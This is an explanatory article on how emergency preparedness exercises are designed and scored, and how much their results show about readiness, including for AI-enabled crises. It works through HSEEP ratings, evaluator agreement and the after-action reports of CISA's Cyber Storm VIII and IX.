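# Preparedness exercises as evidence of readiness for AI-enabled crises

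## What preparedness exercises are and what they can show

Preparedness exercises are rehearsals for emergencies. The people who would respond to a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack work through an invented one, while observers note what goes well and what goes wrong. Hospitals, power companies, armed forces and governments hold them regularly, partly because the worst emergencies are too rare for anyone to learn from experience. Since 2024 governments have also rehearsed crises that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes worse.

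Officials give exercise results considerable weight. The UK Government tells its planners that they cannot consider preparations reliable until exercises have shown that they work. Jackson and McKay (2011) observed in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* that agencies often cite a completed exercise as proof of preparedness, although it is not always clear what the exercise has demonstrated or how much. The central question is therefore what conditions must hold for an exercise result to tell us about a real crisis.

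### Types of exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sets out a common method for American exercises in *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). FEMA separates exercises in which people discuss a response, such as tabletops, from drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, in which people carry out at least part of it. Cyber defenders have added the live-fire exercise.

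| Type | What people really do | What they only talk about or simulate |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss an invented crisis with a facilitator | Every action: nobody sends an order or moves equipment |
| Drill | Carry out a single function, such as decontamination, against a set standard | The rest of the response |
| Functional exercise | Take decisions and pass messages in real time from their usual posts | Usually, the movement of people and equipment |
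| Full-scale exercise | Send people and equipment from several organisations into the field | The hazard itself, and the injuries, which actors portray |
| Live-fire cyber exercise | Defend working computer systems against human attackers on a closed network | The outside world that depends on those systems |

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes two exercises that health services in Manchester held a week apart in March 2017, both using a new plan for sharing out casualties among hospitals. In Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise, 108 health staff, most of them commanders, talked through an emergency with about 400 casualties. Exercise Socrates simulated 187 casualties in real time. Ambulance staff had to match each patient to a hospital with room, and the hospitals had to plan care as the details arrived. Socrates therefore required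 staff to get messages to the hospitals, while commanders at Elsa could simply say where a patient would go.

Tabletop exercises are still useful. They are cheap, they bring together people who rarely meet, and they can reveal, without deploying vehicles, that two agencies each believe the other is in charge. But Skryabina and colleagues report that practice under pressure has exposed errors that discussions missed.

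FEMA also classes games as discussion-based exercises. In a game, two or more teams play under rules, and the organisers either script the consequences of each move or work them out during play. Games allow free play, in which the opposing side chooses its own moves.

### One exercise from start to finish

FEMA illustrates its method with an invented town, Central City, that wants to be ready for a chemical spill. The organisers begin with an objective taken from the city's emergency plan, which requires staff to be able to receive, write and send a public alert within 15 minutes of first hearing of a spill. They then choose a scenario that is plausible and difficult and, above all, gives the staff a reason to send an alert.

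The organisers next break the scenario into injects, the pieces of news that players will receive. They list these in order, each with a time, a sender, a recipient, the message and the expected response. An inject for Central City might be a call from a lorry driver reporting a leak. The organisers hold up to five planning meetings before the exercise, and FEMA advises against major changes to the design from the last meeting onwards.

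During play, the control team delivers the injects and monitors the pace. Some of its members sit in a "simulation cell" and speak for every organisation that is not taking part. If the staff fail to send the alert, the controllers may release a contingency inject, a prompt that gives players another chance to meet the objective. Control teams have sometimes intervened far more heavily. In the US military exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, the organisers refloated ships that the opposing side had sunk.

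Players discuss the exercise as soon as it ends, in a session called a hotwash, and the controllers and evaluators hold their own debrief. The evaluators then compare events with what the city's plans required, look for the root cause of each difference and draft the after-action report. Senior leaders of the organisations that took part review the draft and confirm its findings, and a meeting is then held to seek consensus on strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. Involving these organisations makes it more likely that somebody will act on the report, but it also lets them influence the findings about their own performance.

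Central City's corrective action is a seminar to end the confusion among the organisations that respond to spills. FEMA offers it as a model of a specific, time-bound action, but its two deadlines are for finishing the planning and deciding whom to invite, so the city could meet both without reducing the confusion. FEMA does tell organisations to check that completed corrections have worked, but here that would take another exercise or a real spill.

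The wait between large exercises can be long. GridEx, the main security exercise of the North American electricity industry, takes place every two years. More than 370 organisations joined the eighth edition on 18 and 19 November 2025, and a tabletop exercise followed on 20 November (APPA, 2025). The lessons-learned report came out on 2 March 2026, and the next edition is due in 2027 (APPA, 2026). Even a company that acts on the report at once may therefore wait more than a year for the next full rehearsal. Utility Dive highlighted one of the report's findings, that grid operators are increasingly concerned about their ability to protect equipment from drones. After the previous edition, the organisers drew up an action plan, and Daily Energy Insider reported that several companies had already begun to carry out recommendations.

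### Training people, finding gaps and measuring readiness

Organisers usually hold an exercise for several reasons. Older UK Government guidance on business continuity lists three: validating arrangements, training staff and testing whether procedures and systems work. Jackson and McKay count five, including public education, and note that because exercises are expensive, sponsors sometimes expect a single event to serve them all. The purposes that matter for using an exercise as evidence are training people, finding gaps and measuring readiness, which place conflicting demands on its design.

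FEMA wants facilitators to remind tabletop players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault" environment, and it has evaluators observe without attributing mistakes to individuals. This helps people learn, because they can admit that they do not know the plan, or try an unfamiliar option and hear why it would fail. But it also makes the exercise a weak measure of readiness, because a decision that has no consequences for the player is poor evidence of what the same person would decide with lives, money or a career at stake.

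Giving participants second chances also weakens an exercise as evidence. *The Role of Competing Objectives in Exercise Design and Evaluation*, a practitioner's essay, questions whether anyone can claim to have tested a capability when organisers slowed the exercise down so that responders could understand and perform their duties. Central City's contingency inject raises the same problem. If staff send the alert only after a prompt, they have had useful practice, but the city has not shown that it can warn the public unaided. An after-action report that records the objective as met without mentioning the prompt would mislead its readers.

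Exercises meant to find gaps need harsh conditions. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has urged scenarios that push response systems to breaking point if possible. Jackson and McKay compare this to testing a component at high temperature so that it fails sooner. This finds weak links efficiently, but if the scenario goes far beyond what the system was built to handle, the overload itself may have caused the failures, and they may reveal little about how the system would handle a smaller crisis. A wholly realistic exercise may produce no significant failures, which is informative about performance but gives little help in finding things to fix.

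To measure readiness, organisers need a standard set beforehand, conditions close to those of a real crisis and a control team that does not help the players. Under these conditions, players who go wrong in the first hour may learn very little from the rest of the day. Opinions differ on whether testing or training should come first. The British training body EPC Resilience (2016) puts testing and validating arrangements ahead of training, whereas many tabletops exist mainly to familiarise people with a plan. Either priority is defensible, but it is not defensible to run an exercise as training and then quote its result as a measurement of readiness.

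### When a result carries over to a real crisis

Jackson and McKay offer the clearest way to think about validity, meaning how far a result supports the conclusion people draw from it. They define the reliability of a response system as the probability that it will deliver a given level of help at a future incident. Suppose a relief operation could, at best, feed 1,000 people for a week. Poor coordination between agencies might cut that to 900, and several failures together might cut it to 600. An analyst who can estimate how likely each failure is, and how much it would reduce capacity, can simulate many incidents and work out how often the operation would cope with incidents of each size.

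An exercise is evidence about a particular failure only if that failure could have occurred in play. Vehicles cannot break down in a tabletop exercise, so a report that lists no breakdowns is not evidence that the vehicles are reliable. If a controller uses an inject to declare that the radios are dead, the exercise may show a lot about how well the players manage without them, but not how likely radios are to fail.

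Important failures can occur in an exercise only if it resembles a real crisis closely enough, and it can differ from one in several ways, including the task people perform. People can describe an evacuation if they know the plan, but carrying it out also requires buses, drivers and open roads. In a drill, people perform the real task but in isolation, so the organisers miss failures that would come from other parts of the response.

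What an exercise can show depends just as much on who takes part. If a ministry does not participate, a controller in the simulation cell plays its role, probably responding faster and more helpfully than the ministry would. The exercise then cannot reveal whether the ministry has anyone on duty at night. Similarly, an exercise with a team of experienced volunteers provides little evidence of how the staff on shift would perform in a real crisis.

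Pressure is harder to reproduce. Skryabina and colleagues describe tabletops as low-pressure events that compress time so that players can cover many aspects of a response in one session. Players usually know the date, and FEMA has them briefed before the start. FEMA also advises organisers to check beforehand that all forms of communication work. That check is sensible, but it makes a communications failure less likely during the exercise, and Jackson and McKay use communications between units at the scene and their commanders to illustrate how many things can go wrong in one part of a response. Information in a real crisis is also confusing and sometimes false, so an orderly scenario removes the chance that a commander will act on a wrong report.

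Unlike a flood, an attacker may read the response plan and change course when the defence succeeds. In a functional exercise, controllers typically use the list of injects to keep the players' activity within set boundaries, and a scripted attack arrives on schedule whatever the defenders do. Such an exercise can show that staff know their procedures. Testing whether those procedures would hold against someone trying to defeat them requires free play, and the result then depends on how good the opposing players are.

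One exercise, even a perfectly realistic one, is in Jackson and McKay's words "essentially one observation" of a system whose failures are partly a matter of chance. If a certain failure would occur in one response out of five, a single realistic exercise has an 80 percent chance of missing it. Organisers would need 14 independent exercises for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and on a two-year cycle like that of GridEx, the first and last would be 26 years apart. It is just as easy to misjudge a failure that does appear, because one occurrence does not show whether it is routine or a fluke.

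Jackson and McKay's remedy is to pool evidence from many exercises and real incidents, recording the same kinds of failure each time. Another is to put many organisations through one scenario, as in the 2010 statewide health exercise in California described in *Integrating a framework for conducting public health systems research*. This yields many observations of how agencies behave, but only in one scenario. Neither approach is the norm in the literature. Of the 15 articles in the review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, ten describe a single exercise.

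The most direct way to check whether exercises improve readiness is to see how participants perform in a real emergency. Skryabina and colleagues use a model from education research with four levels of outcome: whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the system produced better results. Health researchers have growing evidence of benefits immediately after an exercise, but little evidence from real major incidents, which are rare and happen without warning. Claims about national readiness concern the fourth level, for which there is the least evidence.

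### Why AI makes the question harder

FEMA tells planners to base exercises on risk assessments and on reports from earlier exercises and real incidents. Planners have decades of such reports for hurricanes but few for crises that AI causes or worsens. An AI crisis scenario therefore rests largely on its writers' beliefs about what AI systems can do and how people would misuse them or lose control of them. Jackson and McKay allow the use of expert opinion where data on failures are missing, and for AI crises there may be little other evidence. If the experts are wrong, a country can rehearse thoroughly for a kind of crisis that never happens.

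AI also changes faster than organisers can complete an exercise cycle. Organisers who follow FEMA's advice freeze the design at the final planning meeting, so the simulated attack and defence will not include AI systems that appear later. Corrective actions based on last year's attack may also be obsolete by the time anyone rehearses them. Using human players to stand in for an AI attacker creates further difficulties, including differences in speed.

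Some of the evidence should stay useful for longer than this suggests. Jackson and McKay give the example of a chemical weapons exercise in which the hazardous-materials response goes badly because of a fault in communications or command. The organisers could work on that fault in an exercise about a different kind of emergency. Responding to an AI-enabled crisis would also require working telephones, clear authority and enough staff, and exercises on storms or epidemics can expose weaknesses in all of these. Such exercises are much less useful for judging how a government would cope with an adversary that acts at machine speed or has abilities nobody has yet seen.

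## How exercise performance is scored

Evaluators of a large exercise have to turn hours of phone calls, decisions and delays into a judgement of how well the response worked. FEMA's method for this is part of the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the source of the Central City example. Evaluators using it assign one of four final ratings, which can leave out much of what happened.

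### From objective to rating

Under HSEEP, planners match each exercise objective to a core capability, a broad function such as planning or public warning. They then write capability targets, which state a task, the scale on which the organisation must perform it and the time allowed. FEMA's model target is to assess, contain and begin to clean up hazardous releases at a given number of sites within a given number of hours of an incident, with both numbers left blank. A city that fills in "two sites" and "four hours" has a standard that an observer can check. Planners also list the critical tasks, the specific actions staff must take to meet the target. Planners put all of this into an exercise evaluation guide, the form that evaluators complete.

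Under HSEEP's *Collecting Data Using Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013), evaluators record how long a task took, the decisions players made and the information they had at the time. Evaluators may note an obvious cause of failure, but they leave recommendations to others. In a tabletop exercise, they record how players said they would perform the tasks, but use the same rating scale. A top rating may therefore mean, for example, that staff contained two leaks or that they convincingly described how they would.

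The definitions in HSEEP's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2013) work as follows:

| Rating | Did players achieve the objective? | What else did the evaluator see? |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges (P) | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added safety risk, no breach of plans or laws |
| Performed with some challenges (S) | Yes | The same as for P, but with room to work more effectively or efficiently |
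| Performed with major challenges (M) | Yes | Harm to other activities, added risk to the public or emergency workers, or a breach of plans or laws |
| Unable to be performed (U) | No | The definition draws no further distinctions |

These ratings are still in use: TRB's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026), from the US Transportation Research Board, has the same four.

Three of the four ratings mean that players achieved the objective. Suppose Central City has 15 minutes to send an alert and sends it in 14, but ties up the line that firefighters need to call for help. The evaluator could properly give an M, and anyone who later reduces the results to "achieved" and "not achieved" would count it as a success. A U also covers very different results, since an alert sent after 16 minutes and one never sent would both earn it. The evaluator's notes would record the difference, which a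 table of ratings would omit.

Evaluators then combine the ratings for individual targets into one rating for the whole capability. HSEEP has no formula for this, so evaluators consider all the target ratings and decide. If staff get a P for drafting the alert, a P for choosing who should receive it and a U for sending it, an average would be fairly high even though nobody received a warning. Sensible evaluators would notice this problem but might still choose different ratings.

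### What the score is for

Similarly, under the World Health Organization (WHO) *DR09 Evaluation Guidance Note*, which covers drills, evaluators compare participants' actions with those expected from plans and standard procedures. Each expected action needs an indicator of success, such as a specific decision. WHO also wants evaluators from different organisations where possible, and they formally evaluate how the drill is run as well as how participants perform.

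Both methods score teams against the existing plan. This is practical, but it limits what a good score can mean, because a team can score well by following a bad plan. Under HSEEP, a team also risks an M rating if it succeeds by departing from the plan.

WHO also uses exercises to assess whole countries. Governments must report each year on their capacities under the International Health Regulations, the binding international rules on health emergencies. WHO's *After Action Reviews and Simulation Exercises* (2018) adds exercises as a voluntary check on whether those capacities work in practice. WHO standardises the reports of these exercises much more than the exercises themselves. An exercise can qualify by testing just one of 13 core capacities, and the country may use any method of adequate quality. The host country reviews and finalises the key findings, then submits a standard short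 report for WHO to publish; the full report is optional.

*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger, 2014) gives a more general account of what a score needs. Savoia and colleagues drew on more than seventy public health exercises that they had designed and evaluated, interviews with 31 evaluators and a panel of 61 practitioners. Their framework has four parts: the purpose of the measurement, the quality of the exercise, the unit under evaluation and the instrument evaluators use.

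The purpose of scoring comes first because it determines what counts as good data. An agency that wants to improve needs detailed notes about its own plans and staff. One that has to account for public money needs standard measures, so that an outsider can compare its results with other agencies' results or with its own earlier ones.

Evaluators mostly watch individuals, but the conclusions are about organisations or whole health systems. If one experienced duty officer handles every call well, an evaluator may credit the organisation with a capability it lacks when that officer is off duty.

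Savoia and colleagues deliberately did not address whether performance in an exercise predicts performance in a real event. Their framework can help an agency measure more carefully what happened in the exercise, which is necessary but falls short of measuring readiness.

In July 2025 Andrea Chambers and colleagues at Public Health Ontario and the University of Toronto published the rapid review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*. They too concluded that evaluation methods should fit an exercise's main purpose. Before-and-after surveys suit exercises that train people. Exercises that look for gaps need detailed debriefs, both immediately and a few weeks later, when participants have had time to reflect. But most of the exercises they reviewed had several aims at once, and few used structured indicators for accountability.

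The evidence behind such advice is thin. Chambers and colleagues screened 353 search results and 86 studies from an earlier review, and 15 met their criteria. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to satisfy more than half the items on a quality checklist, and two satisfied them all. Authors often failed to explain their own role or how they collected and analysed data. Their role matters because many of the findings were the reflections of people who had developed the exercise themselves. The checklist results partly reflect poor reporting, so some of the studies may have been better than they look. Only one reviewer assessed quality, so nobody checked whether a second would have reached the same results.

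### Checklists, times and self-ratings

Evaluators can use a simple checklist to mark whether someone performed a task. Checklists are quick and leave relatively little room for opinion, but they do not record how well a task was done, such as whether a warning was clear or confusing. Savoia and colleagues therefore combined checklists with ten-point scales for how well players performed each task and open questions about why things went wrong. The scales require more judgement than checklists, so evaluators need to know in advance what separates a four from a seven.

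Response times are harder to dispute if everyone agrees when the clock starts and stops. In Central City, an evaluator who starts the clock at the spill will record a longer time for the same performance than one who starts it when staff first hear of the spill. A fast time can also hide a bad decision, such as a prompt alert that names the wrong district. Tabletop exercises cannot provide meaningful response times.

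Many organisers evaluate an exercise by asking the participants how it went. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) covered 29 papers and found that questionnaires and rating scales were among the most common evaluation methods. In one hospital evacuation exercise in New York, for example, participants completed a 15-question self-evaluation with answers from "poor" to "excellent".

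*Evaluation of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports mixed evidence on whether participants overrate their own performance. According to European guidance, self-assessment can inflate confidence, but some studies found good agreement between participants and outside observers, and in another the participants judged themselves more harshly than the evaluators did.

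Skryabina and colleagues developed their own questionnaire and, unusually, tested it. They used Cronbach's alpha to check whether the questions within each scale produced consistent answers. This statistic approaches 1 when people who agree with one item also tend to agree with the others. The scales scored between 0.672 and 0.940 among 97 participants in tabletop exercises and 238 in operational ones, which the team considered good. They also had 27 people complete the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. The results were mixed for the questions about preparation before the exercise and about how well the organisers had run it.

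Consistent answers can still be wrong, since an overconfident nurse can be overconfident on every question. Self-ratings are better evidence about the exercise itself, because participants know whether the scenario made sense, whether a vital colleague was missing and whether they had time to finish. This helps an evaluator decide whether a poor result reflects the organisation or a badly designed exercise.

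### When two evaluators disagree

Outside evaluators remain the usual standard, but their ratings are useful only if another competent evaluator would have given roughly the same ones. Savoia and colleagues call this reliability, meaning that the instrument measures its target the same way each time under the same conditions. A simple test is to have two people score the same tasks without conferring. Jackson and McKay used "reliability" differently, for how dependably a response system works.

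Imagine that evaluators A and B each rate 20 tasks as a pass or a fail:

| | B: pass | B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| A: fail | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The two evaluators agree on 14 of the 20 tasks, or 70 percent, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because both pass most tasks. Each passes 15 of the 20, or 75 percent. If they assigned their ratings at random at that rate, the probability that both would pass a given task would be 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and the probability that both would fail it would be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The total probability of agreement would be 0.625, so they would agree on 12.5 tasks on average.

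Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the evaluators fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.70 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 0.075 ÷ 0.375 = 0.2

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These evaluators agreed on 1.5 more tasks than expected by chance, out of a possible 7.5, which gives a kappa of 0.2. Their disagreement matters most for the failed tasks, which an after-action report most needs to get right. Eight tasks received a fail from at least one evaluator, but only two received a fail from both. If the organisers had sent just one evaluator, the report would have listed five weaknesses, three of which the other evaluator would have disputed.

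Kappa is hard to interpret when evaluators pass nearly every task. Suppose two evaluators rate 20 tasks. Both pass the same 18, and each fails a different one of the remaining two. They agree 90 percent of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero. This does not prove the evaluators incompetent, because with almost no failures to find, they had little opportunity to show that they could recognise one. With HSEEP's four ratings, analysts can use weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between P and S as less serious than one between P and U.

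Training evaluators together and giving them precise definitions should help. Measuring agreement requires two evaluators at the same place who record their ratings before the evaluators' debrief, where their views will start to converge. Many exercises do not have the staff for this. When resources are short, FEMA accepts that one person may serve as both controller and evaluator. That person may then have to score a task after prompting the players to perform it.

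Even if evaluators agreed closely, their ratings could be wrong, because two evaluators from the same agency may share its blind spots.

### How much a pass should change our minds

Even with perfect scoring, a pass can be weak evidence of readiness. Suppose organisations that are ready for a real crisis pass an exercise 90 percent of the time, while those that are not ready pass 60 percent of the time. If an organisation is equally likely to be ready or unready before the exercise, a pass raises the probability that it is ready from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

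Consider a hypothetical group of 100 ready and 100 unready organisations, in which 90 of the ready ones and 60 of the unready ones pass the exercise, making 150 passes. A pass therefore raises the probability that an organisation is ready only from 50 percent to 90 ÷ 150, or 60 percent. Of the 50 organisations that fail, ten are ready and 40 are unready, so a failure lowers the probability to 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent.

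A pass tells us so little because most unready organisations pass too. What counts is the gap between the two pass rates, in proportion to their size, and organisers influence that gap when they choose how difficult to make the exercise. The following figures, also invented, all start from even odds:

| Exercise | Ready organisations that pass | Unready organisations that pass | Probability of readiness after a pass | Probability of readiness after a failure |
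|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 98% | 90% | 52% | 17% |
| The example above | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Demanding | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| Nearly impossible | 10% | 1% | 91% | 48% |

Passing the very easy exercise is almost no evidence that an organisation is ready, although failing it should alarm everyone. Failing the nearly impossible exercise provides little information. The demanding exercise is the most useful of the four for judging readiness, because either result would change our minds considerably. However, 30 percent of ready organisations would fail it and be embarrassed, which may explain why sponsors do not always want one.

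Generous time limits, prompts from controllers, and summaries that count an M rating as a success all make an exercise easier to pass. They mainly help unready organisations, since ready ones would usually have passed anyway.

Under the original assumptions, six passes in a row would raise the probability of readiness from 50 to about 92 percent, but only if each exercise were an independent test. Six passes on a familiar scenario with the same players would raise it far less.

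Nobody knows the true pass rates, and estimating them would take many more studies of real responses, such as the response to the 2017 Manchester bombing. The calculation is still useful because anyone who presents a pass as proof of readiness should be able to explain why an unready organisation would probably have failed.

### Why scores rarely compare

Under HSEEP, each organisation sets its own targets from its own plans and risk assessments, so the ratings measure how it did against those targets. Suppose one city aims to warn the public within 15 minutes and takes 20, while another aims to do so within an hour and takes 50 minutes. The first city may receive a U and the second a P, even though the first was faster.

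American exercises were once evaluated more uniformly. HSEEP's *EEG Library* offered 2008 versions of national evaluation guides for 35 of the 37 capabilities on a federal list. By 2013, FEMA was telling evaluators that a guide written for one organisation was "not transferable to any other organization". Local guides fit local plans better and help an agency find its own weaknesses. But they make it hard to compare cities, or even to compare a city's 2008 result with a recent one, since the two may be based on different guides. WHO (2017) faces the same trade-off, as it published its exercise manual partly to make methods more consistent but told users that they must tailor the materials to local conditions.

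Even if exercises used identical scoring forms, they would not be equally hard. Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found that larger and more diverse communities reported additional communication challenges, so the same score for public warning may represent a greater achievement in a big city than in a small town. Scenarios also change from year to year. WHO (2025) based the third edition of SAPHIRE, an exercise in communication between health authorities in South-East Asia, on the previous year's recommendations and gave it a food safety scenario. This is a sensible way to learn, but if scores had changed, nobody could have said how much of the change came from the new scenario. Teams in a live-fire competition such as Locked Shields face a common scenario, which makes their points easier to compare within a year but not from one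 year to the next.

Comparison works best for narrow functions that organisers test repeatedly. Exercise Crystal, a WHO series in the Western Pacific, tests the national offices that exchange urgent health information with WHO. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) reported in *Exercise Crystal* that these offices had made significant progress in how they function, but that coordination between sectors and WHO's ability to reach the offices by telephone still needed work. Whether someone answers the phone means much the same in every country and year, but it is a very small part of managing an epidemic.

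Savoia and colleagues concluded that useful benchmarks would require many organisations to use the same measures, collect data in a similar way and repeat the process over time. They doubted this would happen in the United States without federal direction, because local agencies prefer their own measures.

Calls for shared criteria continued in 2026. In March, WHO (2026) promoted new guidance on national exercise programmes linked to countries' monitoring systems. It also described HorizonX, its own multi-year exercise series, as a way to measure how systems function rather than their capacity on paper. WHO has deep experience of exercises, but it is not a disinterested judge of their value because it runs and promotes them.

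In an October commentary for FedScoop, *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu made a more specific proposal for cyberattack exercises. She wants government agencies and infrastructure operators to agree before a joint exercise on what success means, because one team may count an alert as a success while another expects investigation and containment. They would then record how long decisions took, whether containment stopped the attacker and how the response affected the service. Hsu also recommends two approaches to security testing, Continuous Threat Exposure Management and Adversarial Exposure Validation. Vendors sell products for both, so they would gain if agencies took her advice. Her advice to agree on definitions is still sound, and following it would cost very little.

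Savoia and colleagues found that many agencies keep exercise data private for fear of public criticism. If shared criteria make scores easier to compare, agencies will have more reason to choose exercises they expect to pass. Any common standard would therefore need to cover the difficulty of the scenario and the help players receive, as well as the form evaluators fill in.

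## Cyber Storm: what a national cyber exercise reports

Cyber Storm is the largest cyber exercise in the United States. Every two years or so, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, brings together companies, federal agencies, states and foreign governments to respond to an invented attack on services such as power, water and banking. CISA and its predecessors ran nine editions between 2006 and 2024. About 2,000 people took part in the seventh, according to CISA (2020). Congress has since designated the series the National Cyber Exercise.

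An early issue was who should coordinate the response to a major attack. *DHS Conducts Three-Day Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, in Defense Daily, describes Cyber Storm III as the first big test of a coordination centre that the department had set up a year earlier. Coordination was still a problem in 2022 and 2024, and the after-action reports for those two years can be used to check whether the exercises lead to improvement.

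### How a distributed exercise works

Cyber Storm is a functional exercise, with players at their own workplaces and a control team in the Washington area. The attack is simulated and never touches live systems. For example, a bank's security team might receive a message, called an inject, describing what its monitoring software has detected. The exercise therefore cannot show whether the software would have raised the alert in a real attack.

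CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) describes about 15 months of preparation. CISA wrote a core scenario, and planners inside each organisation adapted it to their own systems, wrote injects and listed the actions they expected from players. These planners know which systems matter and how their colleagues work, so the attack is likely to be realistic. However, they are also helping to set the difficulty of a test of their own organisation.

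Play ran from 8 a.m. on Tuesday 8 March 2022 until 4 p.m. on Thursday. The control team released more than 2,650 scripted injects, or about 13 for each of the roughly 200 organisations, and improvised others in response to what players did. It also updated simulated news and social media throughout, so that press officers had to respond to angry customers. A debrief, or hotwash, followed on Friday. CISA then collected questionnaires, discussed its initial findings with about 200 people in April and published the report in August.

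### The 2022 and 2024 exercises

The ninth edition followed much the same format. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) describes a different kind of attack, aimed mainly at the food industry.

| | Cyber Storm VIII | Cyber Storm IX |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2022 | April 2024 |
| Participants | More than 2,000 | More than 2,200 |
| Organisations | Over 100 companies in 10 sectors, 33 federal departments and agencies, 9 states, 15 partner nations | Over 100 private organisations in 12 sectors, 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states (some as observers), 11 partner nations |
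| Scenario | Attackers use an unknown software flaw to steal data and spread ransomware through office and industrial networks | Attackers exploit badly configured cloud services |
| Objectives | Examine national plans; explore roles when an attack has physical effects; strengthen information sharing; build public-private partnerships | Evaluate response and collaboration; clarify roles; assess information sharing; review national policy |
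| Results | 5 findings, 17 recommendations | 8 findings, 39 recommendations |

CISA says that both exercises drew on HSEEP principles, but none of the published objectives contains a number. It is hard to see how an exercise could fail to "explore" roles, because that objective has no measurable target like Central City's 15-minute limit for sending an alert.

The first finding in 2022 was that companies made little use of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out who does what in a major attack. They pointed out that the plan was older than CISA, and participants said it did not fully explain how CISA and the FBI divide their work. The second was that agencies and companies still struggled to share information. Some players knew so little about the wider attack that they followed it through the simulated social media. CISA also found that staff needed more training on their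 own response plans, that many organisations ran separate responses for their office and industrial networks, and that organisations with prepared public messages coped better with criticism. The recommendations included revising the national plan with help from industry, declassifying useful intelligence faster and arranging backup means of communication.

The first finding in 2024 was that many cloud customers were surprised by how little their providers could see of their data during an attack, and most had not studied the contracts that set out what help they could expect. CISA also found weak points inside organisations, such as inexperienced help-desk staff. Three findings concerned the federal government: it shared information too slowly, asked victims to report the same attack to several agencies, and had coordination arrangements that few participants understood. The remaining findings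 were that foreign partners could not easily exchange technical details, that the networks through which industries and states share warnings needed closer links, and that people responded faster when they already knew each other. Participants wanted a single place to report attacks, simpler rules for handling sensitive information, and a personal acknowledgement of each report.

### Which problems came back

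Four problems appear in both reports:

| Problem | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| National response plan | Out of date and little used by companies | Still not revised; federal coordination poorly understood |
| Sensitive information | Slow declassification | Long debates over how to label information, much of it from public or private-sector sources |
| Contacts | CISA recommends short guides listing whom to call | Many organisations do not know whom to call |
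| Backup communications | CISA recommends setting them up | Some organisations lose their main channel and have no backup on record |

One explanation is that nobody acted on the lessons. This fits the national plan best, because new players and a harder scenario cannot explain why a document wasn't revised. The plan dates from 2016, and by the time of the 2022 report Congress had told CISA to update it every two years. In September 2024, CISA wrote that a draft would soon be open for public comment.

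Another explanation is that each exercise brought in new participants and gave them a harder problem. Some evidence supports this. The 2022 exercise added the water sector, and the 2024 exercise included 30 private organisations from food and agriculture, which CISA said earlier exercises had under-emphasised. A food company in its first Cyber Storm could lack a backup channel even if every participant from 2022 had since arranged one. But the 2022 exercise also had a record number of returning organisations, and CISA does not report their results separately from those of newcomers. The published evidence on contacts and backup channels is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is right.

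Harder scenarios are a weaker explanation, because finding the right telephone number is no more difficult in a cloud attack than in a ransomware attack. The 2024 exercise was also less demanding than the 2022 one in an important respect. Federal agencies manage a major attack together through the Cyber Unified Coordination Group. In 2022, for the first time in the series, the group formed in response to events in the exercise, and it held daily calls. In 2024, time ran out before participants could see the group fully at work.

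Some lessons seem to have led to change. CISA reported that agencies had become better at producing joint technical warnings since the 2020 exercise, and that intelligence agencies participated more fully after earlier players asked for this. A month after the 2022 exercise, several of the same agencies issued a real joint warning about attackers who could take over industrial control devices. This is encouraging, but the agencies were already working together on real threats and might have done as well without the exercise.

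Other problems may recur because an exercise can expose them but not resolve them. For example, company lawyers worry about liability if the company reports an attack, and intelligence agencies worry about revealing their sources.

Improvements can also be lost. One 2024 finding was that responders depend on personal relationships, which end when people leave. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that staff cuts at CISA and uncertainty about its future had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. This is one anonymous account, but it describes a real-world case of the same problem players had in the 2024 exercise.

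### What the reports leave out

The public reports contain no performance ratings. CISA lists the organisations that took part, from Microsoft to the York Water Company, but attributes failures only to "some" or "many" of them, so outsiders cannot work out how common a weakness was or whether the same organisation had it in more than one exercise. For the 2022 exercise, CISA prepared a more detailed report for participants and let all of them vet the public version before release.

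The omissions make some of the most interesting results hard to interpret. In 2024, some organisations had still not discovered a cloud-related incident after three days of play. CISA does not say how many, or whether they overlooked the evidence or the scenario had not reached that point. It would be alarming if most organisations had overlooked it. Cloud providers in the simulation cell received far fewer calls for help than expected. CISA suggests that customers are slow to contact their providers, which would be a weakness, but also that many may have been able to manage alone, which would be a sign of readiness.

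Similarly, players who reported attacks in 2024 heard nothing back. CISA treats this as a reason companies do not report real attacks. However, it also notes that a shortage of resources limited the part of the exercise in which players could report to the FBI, so at least some of the silence may have been an artifact of the exercise.

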